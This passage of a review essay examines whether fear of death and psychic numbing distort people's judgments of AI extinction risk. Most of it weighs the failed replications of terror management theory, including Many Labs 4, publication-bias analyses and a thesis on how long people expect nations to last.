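# Mortality Salience and Psychic Numbing in Judgments of AI Extinction Risk

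## The claim that fear of death and numbness distort judgments of AI risk

Mortality salience is the state of mind that follows a reminder of one's own death. Psychic numbing is reduced feeling in response to mass death, past or threatened. Both terms come from twentieth-century psychology and psychiatry, where researchers used the first to explain why people defend their cultures so fiercely and the second to explain how survivors of Hiroshima kept going after the bomb. Some AI researchers think that advanced systems could slip out of human control and kill everyone. Others think this very unlikely, and much of the public rarely considers it. In the past twenty years, some writers on AI, most of whom already believe the danger is real, have used the two ideas to explain this disbelief and inattention. They claim that people judge the risk of human extinction badly because extinction is too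 frightening to think about or too large to feel.

### Who makes the claim

*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes a blunt version of this claim. It says that most people first meet the idea of extinction by AI with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after long thought. According to the guide, people cope with bad news through denial and compartmentalisation, which means keeping an unwelcome belief separate from their other beliefs, and they are especially prone to denial about their own death. PauseAI applies the same explanation to critics who call AI safety a cult or a plot by technology companies to promote their products, saying they may find these stories more comforting than a real threat. The guide also quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, who explained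 that he was slow to worry because the ego resists the thought that decades of one's own work might be dangerous. His explanation concerns professional pride and doesn't depend on a theory about death.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a more academic version of the claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which is about how campaigners should talk to the public about AI. They name "mortality avoidance" as a barrier to warnings of extinction. They argue that people reminded of death protect their self-esteem and their existing view of the world by playing down, avoiding or rejecting the message. People would therefore notice a slogan as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues make an exception for people who already work on AI safety, whom they consider unusual in being able to face these warnings and remain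 effective. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such messages.

The evidence from Trippenbach and colleagues includes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and messages about existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent ruin) did worst in every demographic group. The researchers also note that about 60% of people in various polls express concern about loss of control over AI, yet no mass movement has followed. All of this concerns what people do, and a reader who ignores a warning may have lowered their estimate of the risk or may simply have more pressing worries. Trippenbach and colleagues offer two rival explanations for why extinction messages did badly, which are that people grasp exponential growth poorly and that they struggle with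 dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. A message test of this kind cannot distinguish these explanations from fear of death.

Two of the paper's own examples fit poorly with mortality avoidance. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed opinion and policy although its subject was mass death. In late August 2025, news of suicides linked to AI finally raised public searches for "AI regulation". If reminders of death reliably drove audiences away, neither should have had these effects. Trippenbach and colleagues explain both by personal relevance, since many viewers in 1983 remembered the Second World War and any parent can imagine losing a child. That is a good explanation, but it leaves little for mortality avoidance to explain.

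The earliest and most cautious statement of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction by AI since the 2000s. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006; printed in 2008) reviews known errors of human judgment and asks which might affect thinking about global catastrophe. One is scope insensitivity, in which the value people assign hardly changes when the size of the harm changes greatly. Fear is the last of ten possible reasons the chapter lists for why people do so little about such risks. Yudkowsky suggests that the prospect of extinction is so unpleasant that it may spur people to look harder for arguments that humanity will survive than for arguments that it will not. He also notes, in what he calls an anecdotal observation, that people who would never hurt a child can calmly say that the species may not deserve to survive.

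### Where the two ideas come from

According to *The Arithmetic of Compassion* in The New York Times, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term "psychic numbing" for a condition that enabled survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to withstand the trauma. The term originally described a protective response in people who had seen the dead. Lifton's book about the Hiroshima survivors, *Death in Life*, came out in 1967.

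In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2007) extended the idea to people who have seen only a number. To explain why decent people ignore genocide, he starts with affect, the quick sense that something is good or bad, which gives information its meaning and moves people to help. Affect depends on images and attention, and a death toll evokes few images and attracts little attention. Slovic also applies a principle from the study of the senses. Just as a light four times as intense as another may look only twice as bright, each further death may add less to what people feel. He calls this psychophysical numbing, and experimenters have looked for it in choices about saving lives. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, whom both Slovic and Yudkowsky quote, described it in himself when he thought about nuclear war: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering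 by a hundred million."

The idea about fear has a separate origin. The cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that awareness of death, and the denial of it, drive much of human activity. The book won a Pulitzer Prize, but most academics dismissed Becker's work as untestable or wildly speculative. The social psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon came across the book in 1980, thought they could test its ideas, and published terror management theory in 1986.

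Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (1998), in *Tales from the Crypt*, argue that humans share other animals' drive to stay alive, but only humans are intelligent enough to know that they will die, possibly from a cause they can neither foresee nor prevent. Constant awareness of this would terrify them and leave them unable to act. In their theory, people control this terror through a cultural worldview, a shared set of beliefs that gives the world order, meaning and permanence, and promises immortality to those who live up to its standards. The immortality may be literal, as in heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic, through works or fortunes that outlast their maker. Self-esteem is the sense of meeting these standards and therefore qualifying for the worldview's protection.

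No one can prove a worldview true, so its power to reassure depends on other people's agreement. People who believe something different are therefore a threat, and Solomon and colleagues say the usual reactions are to belittle them or convert them. The theory therefore predicts that a reminder of death should increase worldview defence, so that people judge supporters of their culture more kindly and its critics more harshly. Experimenters have tested this prediction many times, and not all of them have confirmed it.

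Fear and numbness are close to opposites, though writers on AI tend to mention them together as if each supported the other. Terror management theory describes people who defend themselves because they would otherwise feel too much, whereas Slovic describes people in whom the feeling never arises, so they have nothing to defend against. The difference affects how to talk to someone who shrugs at the end of the world. PauseAI recommends making it personal by saying that humanity is your friends, your family and yourself, and that all of them will die. This is sensible if the person is numb, but if the person is afraid, it is exactly the kind of message that Trippenbach and colleagues expect people to reject.

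### Conscious and unconscious defences

Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Solomon later divided the defences against death into two kinds. Proximal defences address conscious thoughts of death directly. For example, a smoker reads the warning on a packet, remembers a grandfather who smoked until ninety, resolves to give up next year and puts the packet away. Distal defences deal with thoughts of death that have left awareness but could still easily come to mind, and they have no logical connection with dying. For example, a woman comes home from a funeral, spends the evening on other things, and is then unusually angry with a foreign columnist who mocks her country.

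The distinction matters for AI because only proximal defences shift risk judgments in a predictable direction. A reader who responds to an extinction warning by immediately deciding that AI capable of it is a century away has lowered their estimate of the risk. Distal defences strengthen whatever worldview a person already has. They could lead someone who believes in technological progress to trust AI companies more, while someone whose friends and colleagues all expect catastrophe might come to expect it more firmly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer from worldview defence that most of the public will dismiss extinction messages. This assumes that the messages attack most people's worldview, which they would need to show separately.

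### Probability, badness and response

A bias could act on a person's risk estimate (the probability P they state for human extinction through AI), the judged badness V (how terrible they think extinction would be), or their response (whatever they then do, from changing the subject to changing career). In decision theory, the expected loss is P multiplied by V. PauseAI uses this calculation when it argues that a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths deserves as much concern as the certain death of 80 million people.

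Suppose now that one person counts every life equally, while another feels the deaths of N people only as the square root of N. The square root is an illustration borrowed from Slovic's example of brightness, and no one has measured it for extinction. With the same probability, the two get:

Every life counts equally: 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

Numbed: 0.01 × √8,000,000,000 ≈ 894

The numbed person also gives a weight of about 894 to the certain death of 800,000 people, because 894 is roughly the square root of 800,000. Numbing has cut this person's concern to a hundredth of what it would have been. Yet a survey of probabilities would find no difference between the two people, because both would answer "1%".

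Denial can produce the same behaviour as numbing. A third person may feel every death in full but, through denial, lower their estimate of the probability from 1% to 0.01%. The expected loss is again 800,000 deaths, and this person will do about as much as the numbed one. People's behaviour therefore cannot show which distortion is affecting them, or whether any is. PauseAI lists powerlessness among the obstacles to action, and a person who feels powerless may have a high P and an enormous V. Yudkowsky points to another obstacle, the presence of other people. In a well-known experiment, 75% of people sitting alone in a room reported smoke coming from under a door, but groups of three reported it only 38% of the time, although the smoke was equally visible.

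P and V are formally separate, but people may not keep them separate when they judge a risk. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which information about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power lowered people's judgments of its risks, although the benefits had no logical bearing on the risks. The participants seem to have based both judgments on a single overall feeling. If people judge AI in this way, numbness could affect P as well as V, so a catastrophe that arouses no dread might also seem less likely. This possibility needs testing, and the square-root example does not support it.

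Fear could affect P through ordinary reasoning. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who observed that people hold unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard. They ask whether the evidence allows a conclusion they want, but whether it compels one they don't want. Evidence about a future technology almost never compels a conclusion, so a person who applies the stricter standard to extinction can reject it indefinitely without making an obvious mistake.

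### The same charge from both sides

People who think the danger is small also offer psychological explanations for the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) uses several language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme. The revised version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Its catalogue of arguments about extinction lists six speakers under complacency and denial. Together they argue that people do not grasp the danger viscerally, and that researchers and institutions deny the risks or censor themselves because the risks are unsettling. Among the optimists, two speakers trace the fear of AI to a century of fiction about robot takeovers. Another attributes it to status anxiety in prominent male scientists, who are used to being the cleverest people around and now face a cleverer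 machine. Another compares belief in AI doom to a new religion.

Ten speakers are too few to show how common each accusation is, but the study's broader results are more informative. Truong and colleagues looked for the root of each disagreement about extinction, the first point where two speakers' reasoning diverges. About two-thirds of the roots were claims about how things work or forecasts of what will happen. Only 11% were judgments of good and bad, a smaller share than expected given how many such judgments the arguments contained. In one typical pair, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI under control. These speakers disagree about P and largely agree about V, so numbness to large numbers is an unpromising explanation of their dispute.

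This result is weaker evidence against the claim about fear of death than against the claim about numbness. Truong and colleagues analysed the reasons speakers gave, without assuming the speakers were sincere. Someone who cannot bear the thought of extinction will not usually say so on a podcast. They will say that progress is gradual and that engineers will add safeguards. Someone without that fear who had studied the matter and found it reassuring would give the same reasons.

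Terror management theory cannot be used to decide between the camps either, because it can explain the motives of both. An engineer may gain symbolic immortality from building a machine that outlasts everyone now alive, and a campaigner may gain it from helping to save the species. Each can accuse the other of holding a belief because it is comforting. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is high, but he gives his opponents one of their better arguments. He complains that reporters cite the *Terminator* films as if they were historical cases, and stories that people know are invented can still influence their forecasts.

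Even if one of these accusations is correct, and a researcher says "one in ten thousand" only because a larger number would be unbearable, the number may still be right. Concluding that a belief is false because it has a bad origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilisation. A critic might read the book as a symptom of the author's inability to cope with a complex technological society, and might even be right about the author, but finding the yearly chance of an impact requires studying astronomy and the historical record. Yudkowsky advises first showing where an opponent has the facts wrong, because the opponent's psychology is irrelevant if the facts are right.

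An expert's motives matter when the expert gives an estimate without reasons. Most expert surveys collect only probabilities, so readers cannot check the reasoning and have to trust the expert. Evidence of bias lowers that trust, and averaging many experts' estimates does not remove a bias they all share. Correcting an estimate, however, requires knowing the direction and size of the bias. A reader who knows only that the estimate is biased has to find another source.

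### What the claim would need

The claim that fear or numbness distorts judgments of AI extinction risk requires evidence of three things. First, the mechanism must exist, meaning that a reminder of death, or a larger number of victims, changes what people think or feel when other things stay the same. Second, it must affect judgments of this kind. An experiment in which students become harsher towards a critic of their country does not measure how likely they think human extinction is or how bad they think it would be, and its result does not automatically carry over to those judgments. Third, the effect must be large enough to matter. If one researcher estimates the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, a bias that lowers the first estimate by a fifth still leaves it at 8%, so most of the disagreement remains.

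Three terms help in judging such evidence. An effect size expresses the strength of an effect in standard units. For example, d = 0.5 means that the averages of two groups are half a standard deviation apart. Preregistration means that researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, which inflates the average published effect.

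In 2006 there was some evidence for the psychological mechanisms behind the claim, but none that they distorted judgments of AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, so he had to argue by analogy from other studies. In one of them, people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Researchers have since begun to run experiments that ask people about extinction directly.

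## Does a reminder of death change people's attitudes? The Many Labs 4 replication

Trippenbach and colleagues expect worldview defence to make the public reject warnings of extinction. Most of the evidence for worldview defence comes from one kind of experiment, which takes less than half an hour and needs little more than a questionnaire.

### The standard experiment

The experimenter gives two questions about death to a randomly chosen half of the participants. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), participants first describe "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you", then write, as specifically as they can, what they think will happen to them as they die and once they are dead. About 80% of the experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis used questions like these, according to *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional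 and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022).

The other half of the participants answer the same questions about something else, often dental pain. Dental pain is unpleasant and personal but not fatal, so if the two groups later behave differently, general unpleasantness is a poor explanation. Some experimenters use watching television instead, which is a weaker comparison because writing about death may simply leave people in a worse mood than writing about television.

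Many experimenters then add a delay task, usually a questionnaire on which participants rate how strongly they feel each of twenty moods, such as "interested" or "distressed". They add the delay because worldview defence is a distal defence, which the theory expects only after thoughts of death have left awareness. An experimenter who measured attitudes immediately might therefore miss it.

Finally, participants read two short essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. After each essay, they rate how much they like the author, how intelligent and how knowledgeable the author seems, how much they agree with the essay, and how accurate it is, typically on a nine-point scale. The experimenter averages the five ratings for each essay and subtracts the critical essay's average from the favourable essay's. Americans usually prefer the favourable essay whatever they wrote about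 earlier, so the theory predicts a larger difference in the death group than in the control group.

### The original result and the published average

Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and two colleagues published a well-known version of this experiment in 1994. In their Study 1, Americans who had reflected on their own death preferred the pro-American author by a wider margin than Americans who had thought about watching television. Researchers went on to run hundreds of similar experiments, measuring many outcomes, including judgments of political leaders and willingness to serve in the army.

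Burke, Martens and Faucher combined the results of these studies in 2010 and found an average effect of d = 0.82, according to Sætrevik and Sjåstad. That is unusually large for social psychology. It means that the average person in the death group scores higher than about 79% of the control group. But the average is not corrected for publication bias, and many of the studies were small. Rife and colleagues mention samples of as few as 17 people. In a small sample, only a large difference is statistically significant, so publication bias inflates the results of small studies most.

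### Many Labs 4

When a replication fails, the original researchers often reply that the replicators lacked the necessary expertise. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022), the largest test of the essay experiment, was designed to find out whether advice from the original researchers helps. The team needed a finding that would probably replicate but might depend on practical know-how, and they chose Study 1 of the 1994 paper.

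Twenty-one laboratories in the United States took part. About half were "In House" labs, which could not ask experts for help and built their own versions of the study from the published description. The "Author Advised" labs all followed one procedure, which the organisers had developed through long correspondence with several of the original authors and other specialists. Each lab filmed a rehearsal with a mock participant to check quality.

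Neither set of labs reproduced the effect. The average across all labs was g = 0.07 (g is d with a small correction for sample size), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, which includes zero and ends far below 0.82. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff called this "the worst possible outcome" for the project's original purpose, because no one can measure whether advice strengthens an effect that doesn't appear.

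The preprint by Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) gave a sample of 2,220 people in 21 labs, whereas the published article gives a final sample of 1,550 people in 17 labs. Most of the difference arose because the organisers discarded data that some In House labs had collected before 15 February 2017, when the organisers preregistered their analysis. This removed about 560 people, a quarter of the total, and one whole lab. The organisers also excluded three labs with 60 or fewer participants. The conclusion was the same in both versions.

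A better reason for doubt is that the labs collected their data from September 2016 to May 2017. Donald Trump won the presidential election during that period, and at least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study then. The objection is plausible because, in a bitter election year, an essay praising America may have sounded to some students like a defence of the other party. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff accept that death reminders might work only in certain political climates or after events such as terrorist attacks. If so, the effect is much less general than the theory implies, and it poorly explains why people dismiss warnings about AI year after year.

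### The dispute over whom to count

Soon after the 2019 preprint appeared, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (a founder of the theory) published a critique, which Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues recount in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*. Chatard and colleagues argued that the preregistered plan had required at least 40 people in each condition, or 80 per lab, and that Klein's team had included labs that fell short. When Chatard's team kept only the labs that met this minimum, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

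It is reasonable to hold researchers to their own plan, but the critics' main analyses also kept only the Author Advised labs, which left seven labs and 699 people. A pro-American essay can support a participant's worldview only if the participant already holds that worldview, so the original authors had advised looking at white participants born in the United States or, more strictly, at those who also identified strongly with the country. These restrictions reduced the sample to 378 and 225 people, respectively. Chatard and colleagues had objected to small labs because small samples often miss real effects, but their own analysis ended up with about a tenth of the original participants.

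Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), which became the paper by Hoogeveen and colleagues after Klein's final article came out. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A null result on an ordinary significance test could mean either that there is no effect or that there are too few data to tell, and a Bayes factor can help distinguish the two. If the Bayes factor is 10 to 1 for "no effect", someone who began with even odds should end about 91% confident that there is none.

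Hoogeveen and colleagues applied every combination of the exclusion rules under discussion, without judging whose exclusions were right. This produced 45 different datasets, and they calculated a Bayes factor for each. In 43 of them, the evidence favoured no effect, by between 1.3 to 1 and 17 to 1. The other two favoured an effect by less than 2 to 1, which is very weak evidence. All the usable data together, from 2,211 people in 21 labs, favoured no effect by about 10 to 1.

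On the critics' preferred data, the estimated effect rose from d = 0.08 to 0.14 and then 0.18 as the restrictions on participants became tighter. All three intervals included zero, and the last ran from −0.12 to 0.49, so the rise is weak evidence that the effect appears when the right people are tested. When Hoogeveen and colleagues applied the same restrictions to every lab, the estimates were 0.01, −0.04 and 0.05, with no such rise. They also found evidence against real differences between labs. If expert advice had been essential, the labs that received it should have had different results from the rest.

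A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts. Hoogeveen and colleagues assumed an effect of about d = 0.4. When they halved this, the evidence against an effect in Klein's final sample fell from about 5:1 to about 3:1. Many Labs 4 is therefore good evidence against a moderate effect but weak evidence against a tiny one. Hoogeveen and colleagues argue that a tiny effect would do little to reassure researchers in the field, because most past studies were far too small to detect it.

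### Two more failures

Sætrevik and Sjåstad ran the experiment twice and preregistered both plans. In the first, 101 Norwegian psychology students came to a laboratory, wrote about death or toothache, and later rated essays for and against Norway. The death group preferred the patriotic essay by 2.3 points and the toothache group by 2.4, a difference of d = 0.04 in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The experiment had no formal delay task, but participants spent about five minutes naming the colours of words before they saw any essays. The students also rated two essays about how Norway should respond to terrorism, one defending democratic rights and the other favouring surveillance and control. A reminder of death should strengthen any central cultural value, but it made no significant difference to these ratings either.

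The second experiment, with 784 American participants recruited online, followed the traditional procedure more closely. It used the American essays, with the mood questionnaire as a delay. The death group preferred the pro-American essay by 1.15 points and the toothache group by 1.17, a difference of d = 0.01. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this result, since 98% of participants wrote relevant answers to the opening questions. The essay measure could also detect differences in patriotism, since conservative participants scored much higher on it than liberal ones.

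One result in the second experiment was statistically significant. Sætrevik and Sjåstad asked participants how they would divide a million-dollar lottery prize. They expected the death group to give more to friends and charities, perhaps in the hope of being remembered by more people, but the death group gave less. In the Norwegian experiment, the death group had given more, though not significantly, so both differences are most likely due to chance.

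Other teams have had similar results. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, pooled a series of their own failed replications and found an overall effect that did not differ significantly from zero. They could not tell whether the cause was their methods, online recruitment or changes in society.

### Do the prompts make people think about death?

These failures may have occurred because the writing task did not keep death in people's minds, or because it did so without changing their attitudes. Rife and colleagues tested whether the task works as a reminder by replicating a 2012 experiment by Trafimow and Hughes with 3,447 students at 22 labs in 11 countries.

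Students wrote online about death or dental pain. Some then did a word puzzle immediately, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel and answered questions on it. In one version of the puzzle, they filled in the missing letters of 25 words. Six had a possible solution related to death. For example, COFF _ _ could become "coffee" or "coffin", and SK _ _ L could become "skill" or "skull". In the other version, from the 2012 experiment, they made five words from a set of letters.

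Writing about death brought death to mind, but only slightly. Students in the death group completed an average of 0.17 more death-related words than the dental-pain group (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29). When they made their own words, the difference was 0.06. The effect was stronger without the delay. Among students who had written about death, those who went straight to the puzzle completed 0.2 more death-related words than those who read the hotel article first.

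This contradicts the usual account of the delay. Greenberg and colleagues had argued in 1994 that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that the thoughts rebound a few minutes later. If so, the students who waited should have produced more death-related words. An earlier meta-analysis by Steinman and Updegraff had found more death thoughts after longer delays, but it compared different studies, whereas Rife and colleagues assigned the delay at random. Terror management researchers often find changes in attitudes only after a delay. A published reply, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, says they adopted the idea of suppression and rebound afterwards to explain this. It warns that ignoring the new evidence "trends toward degenerative science", meaning research that protects a theory by adding assumptions to fit each result.

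Rife and colleagues suggest that their result may be ordinary priming, with no special role for death, since almost any topic makes related words come to mind more easily. They also doubt that a difference of a fifth of a word is enough to make people more patriotic.

*Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, a second reply, defends the theory on similar grounds. It notes that death rarely came to mind even in the strongest condition. When students made their own words immediately after writing about death, only 76 of 329 produced any death-related word. The reply compares the writing task to a hotplate that is warm but not hot enough to hurt. An experimenter who compared it only with a cooler plate would wrongly conclude that heat has nothing to do with pain. Worldview defence may likewise need more thoughts of death than the writing task produces, which might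 explain why Many Labs 4 found no effect.

The suggestion is hard to check, because Many Labs 4 did not measure thoughts of death. Most of the studies in the 2010 average used the same writing task, so if the task is too weak to produce worldview defence now, the theory's defenders need to explain how it produced an effect of 0.82 then. The reply suggests that today's participants may take online studies less seriously, and that students may already have been busy managing thoughts of death during the pandemic, when Rife and colleagues collected their data. Rife and colleagues expected the pandemic to have the opposite influence, by making death easier to think about. The pandemic cannot explain the Many Labs 4 result, because that project finished in 2017.

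### Adding up the published studies

A few large failed replications don't automatically outweigh hundreds of positive results, so it matters how much of an effect remains in the published studies after correcting for publication bias. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate this in *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), which covers 643 to 825 studies, depending on the analysis. They used several correction methods because each makes different assumptions about how results go missing.

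One family of methods uses the fact that small studies give noisier estimates. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, a statistician can fit a line through the results and extend it to estimate the effect in a study with no sampling error. Here that estimate was zero or slightly negative. Selection models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjust the average for this. They still found a significant positive effect, as did an average weighted toward studies with adequate power.

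Two further methods, p-curve and the related z-curve, use only the significant results. If there were no real effect, these results would be spread evenly from barely significant to very strong, whereas a real effect produces more results at the strong end. Statisticians can use this pattern to estimate power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. For the significant studies, p-curve gave an average power of 25% and z-curve gave 19%. If researchers repeated these studies exactly, only about one in four or five would produce a significant result again.

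Chen and colleagues conclude that at least some studies detect a real effect, but that effects vary widely and many individual findings are probably spurious. They advise future replicators to follow expert guidance strictly and to plan for an effect of r = .18.

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who writes the blog Replication Index, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data in *R.I.P Terror Management*. He argues that the methods conflict less than Chen and colleagues suggest, and that the methods that properly account for the selection of significant results all find no credible evidence in the literature. His own z-curve analysis estimates that about 11% of all tests would have been significant before selection by journals and researchers, with an interval from 5% to 21%. Because 5% would be significant by chance if none of the tested effects existed, he cannot rule out that every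 positive result is false.

Schimmack cannot show that all the significant results are false either. From the same analysis, he estimates that at most 43% of them are false positives, with an interval from 20% to 100%. He mainly disagrees with Chen and colleagues about how much the studies vary in quality. They treat the literature as a mixture of good and bad studies, so a low average could conceal some solid findings. Schimmack finds that a model in which every study has the same low power fits about as well, apart from 15 studies with extremely strong results. He says these 15 might be worth repeating, but that errors or fraud can also produce very strong results. His argument is stronger on this point, because no one has yet identified in advance which studies are the good ones. Many Labs 4 repeated the most obvious candidate, a classic study, with expert advice and failed to replicate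 its result.

### How many people a study needs

The recommended effect of r = .18 makes it possible to work out what the older studies could have detected. First, r has to become a difference between two groups:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.36 / 0.984 ≈ 0.37

Chance also creates differences between groups, and the standard error of d measures their typical size. With n people in each group, it is roughly √(2/n). Past studies averaged around 28 people per group, according to Chen and colleagues, whom Schimmack quotes. The standard error is then about 0.27, and a result must be about twice that, 0.54, to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.37, a study reaches significance only when chance pushes its result above that threshold, which happens about 27% of the time. With 200 people per group, the standard error falls to 0.10 and the threshold to 0.20, and about 95% of studies reach significance.

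The same calculation for other possible effects gives these chances of a significant result:

| True effect | 28 people per group | 200 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.82, the published average in 2010 | 85% | over 99% |
| d = 0.37, the effect Chen and colleagues recommend planning for | 27% | 95% |
| d = 0.07, the estimate from Many Labs 4 | 6% | 11% |

The threshold of 0.54 also explains how the published average could be so high. Suppose every study had 28 people per group and journals printed only significant results in the predicted direction. The printed studies would average about 0.7 if the true effect were 0.37, and about 0.64 even if it were zero. Real journals are less strict and real samples vary in size, but an average of 0.82 from studies like these is poor evidence that the effect is large, or even that it exists.

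Chen and colleagues suggest 200 people per group for future studies. Schimmack replies that even this would give less than 50% power, which implies that the true d is below about 0.2. The large replications support him for the essay experiment. Many Labs 4 had almost 800 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.37 nearly every time, and the upper end of its interval was 0.17. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's online experiment was also large enough to detect an effect of 0.37 nearly every time. Their Norwegian experiment adds less to the case because, although it would have detected an effect of 0.82, its chance of detecting one of 0.37 was only a little better than even.

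In Sætrevik and Sjåstad's online experiment, individual scores had a standard deviation of about two points. On that scale, the 2010 average would correspond to a shift of about 1.6 points in people's preference for the pro-American essay, Chen and colleagues' figure to about 0.7, and the Many Labs 4 estimate to about 0.14. A researcher would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the last. Trippenbach and colleagues' argument requires worldview defence to be strong enough to turn much of the public against a warning, but the best tests of the essay experiment are consistent only with a very small effect or none. A few researchers have measured something closer to risk estimates by asking people reminded of death how long they expect their nation or humanity to last.

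## Do death reminders change how long people expect a nation or humanity to last?

According to terror management theory, people have a personal reason to care how long their country survives. A Canadian with no children and no famous works can still hope that something of herself will live on in Canada. This symbolic immortality lasts only as long as the nation does, so she has a motive to believe that Canada will endure, and the motive should be strongest soon after she has thought about her own death. Scott (2019) calls this the immortality hypothesis in *Awareness and Athanasia*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta.

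Worldview defence can raise or lower risk estimates, but the immortality hypothesis predicts that death reminders will lower them, because someone who now expects a group to last longer should also think it less likely to end soon. The reaction should be strongest for human extinction. A person who loses hope in Canada's future can still put their hopes in science or grandchildren, but human extinction would end all of these and leave only a literal afterlife. The theory therefore implies that a death reminder should lower people's estimates of extinction risk, at least among those who don't expect to go to heaven.

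An early experiment tested a similar question about the past. In *Perceived collective continuity and ingroup identification as defence against death awareness* (Sani, Herrera and Bowe, 2008), 88 students at the University of Valencia wrote about either their own death or their next important exam. After a mood questionnaire and a word puzzle, they rated twelve statements about Spain's continuity from 1 to 7. The death group averaged 5.27 and the exam group 4.93, a difference of about d = 0.6. A follow-up, *Why Does Ingroup Identification Shield People from Death Anxiety?*, also found that a death reminder increased perceived continuity.

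The statements included "Spanish people have passed on their traditions across different generations" and "Major phases in Spanish history are linked to one another". A person can agree with both and still expect Spain to break up next year. Scott adds that agreeing with them is partly a way of approving of one's culture, so the result could be ordinary worldview defence. Sani and colleagues also argue that the sense of continuity came first and strengthened the students' identification with Spain. Part of their evidence is a test statistic of 1.96 for this order, which is at the usual threshold for significance, and 1.76 for the reverse order. They say their analysis "unequivocally demonstrates" that identification did not come first, but the two numbers are too close to support such confidence.

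### How long will Canada last?

In his first study, Scott directly asked 102 Canadian students how long they thought Canada would last. They first wrote about either death or dental pain, then filled in two long questionnaires as a delay. Next, in what they believed was a survey of scientific attitudes, they read about cliodynamics, a field that tries to predict the rise and fall of societies from historical data. They then named the greatest risk to Canada's survival and marked their estimate on a 17-centimetre line running from 0 to 10,000 years. Scott measured each mark with a ruler, counting each centimetre as 588 years.

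Most group averages fell between 3,000 and 6,500 years, which are strange forecasts for a country founded in 1867. Anchoring, the pull of a number or scale shown in the question, probably explains much of this, since the middle of the line is 5,000 years. Both groups saw the same line, so anchoring cannot by itself create a difference between them. But a difference of 1,000 years is a difference of 1.7 centimetres in where students marked the line, and may not reflect any firm belief about times that distant.

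At the start of term, the students had rated how strongly they identified as Canadian. Scott predicted that the death reminder would raise estimates especially among strong identifiers, and he planned to test this with a regression that used each student's exact score. The regression showed no significant effect. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was .12 for the reminder itself and .22 for its predicted interaction with Canadian identity. Researchers usually require a value below .05. Scott had wanted more participants but ran out of time before the end of term.

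He then tried a different analysis, keeping only the third of students who identified most strongly with Canada and the third who identified least, which left 67 people. Among the strong identifiers, those who had written about death expected Canada to last 6,520 years on average, compared with 3,187 years for those who had written about dental pain. The weak identifiers' averages were almost the same in both groups, at 4,443 and 4,493 years.

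Very few people produced the gap of 3,333 years. The averages in the thesis imply that there were 15 strong identifiers in the death group and 14 in the dental-pain group. Part of the gap also comes from an oddly low figure in the dental-pain group, where strong identifiers gave Canada 1,300 years less than weak identifiers did. Scott had predicted that strong identifiers would give longer estimates in general. If the two kinds of identifiers in that group had given equal estimates, with the weak identifiers' figure unchanged, the gap would have been more than a third smaller.

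Scott also analysed only the 57 students who scored at least 6 out of 7 on Canadian identity, a cut-off that an earlier study had used for recruitment. The estimates were 5,251 years against 2,985 (d = 0.81). This cut-off is better justified than splitting the sample into thirds, but Scott applied it to the same data after the planned test had failed, so the result is not separate evidence. He warns that splitting a continuous score into groups produces more false positives and exaggerates effects, and he calls the findings preliminary.

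### Patriots without an afterlife

For his second study, Scott recruited 272 Americans online and asked how long the United States would last. He also predicted that a death reminder would raise the estimates only of patriotic people who doubt that there is an afterlife, because people who expect to live on in heaven have less need to live on through America. This result would help answer the objection that long estimates merely express pride in one's country, since a reminder that simply made people prouder should have the same effect whether or not they believed in heaven.

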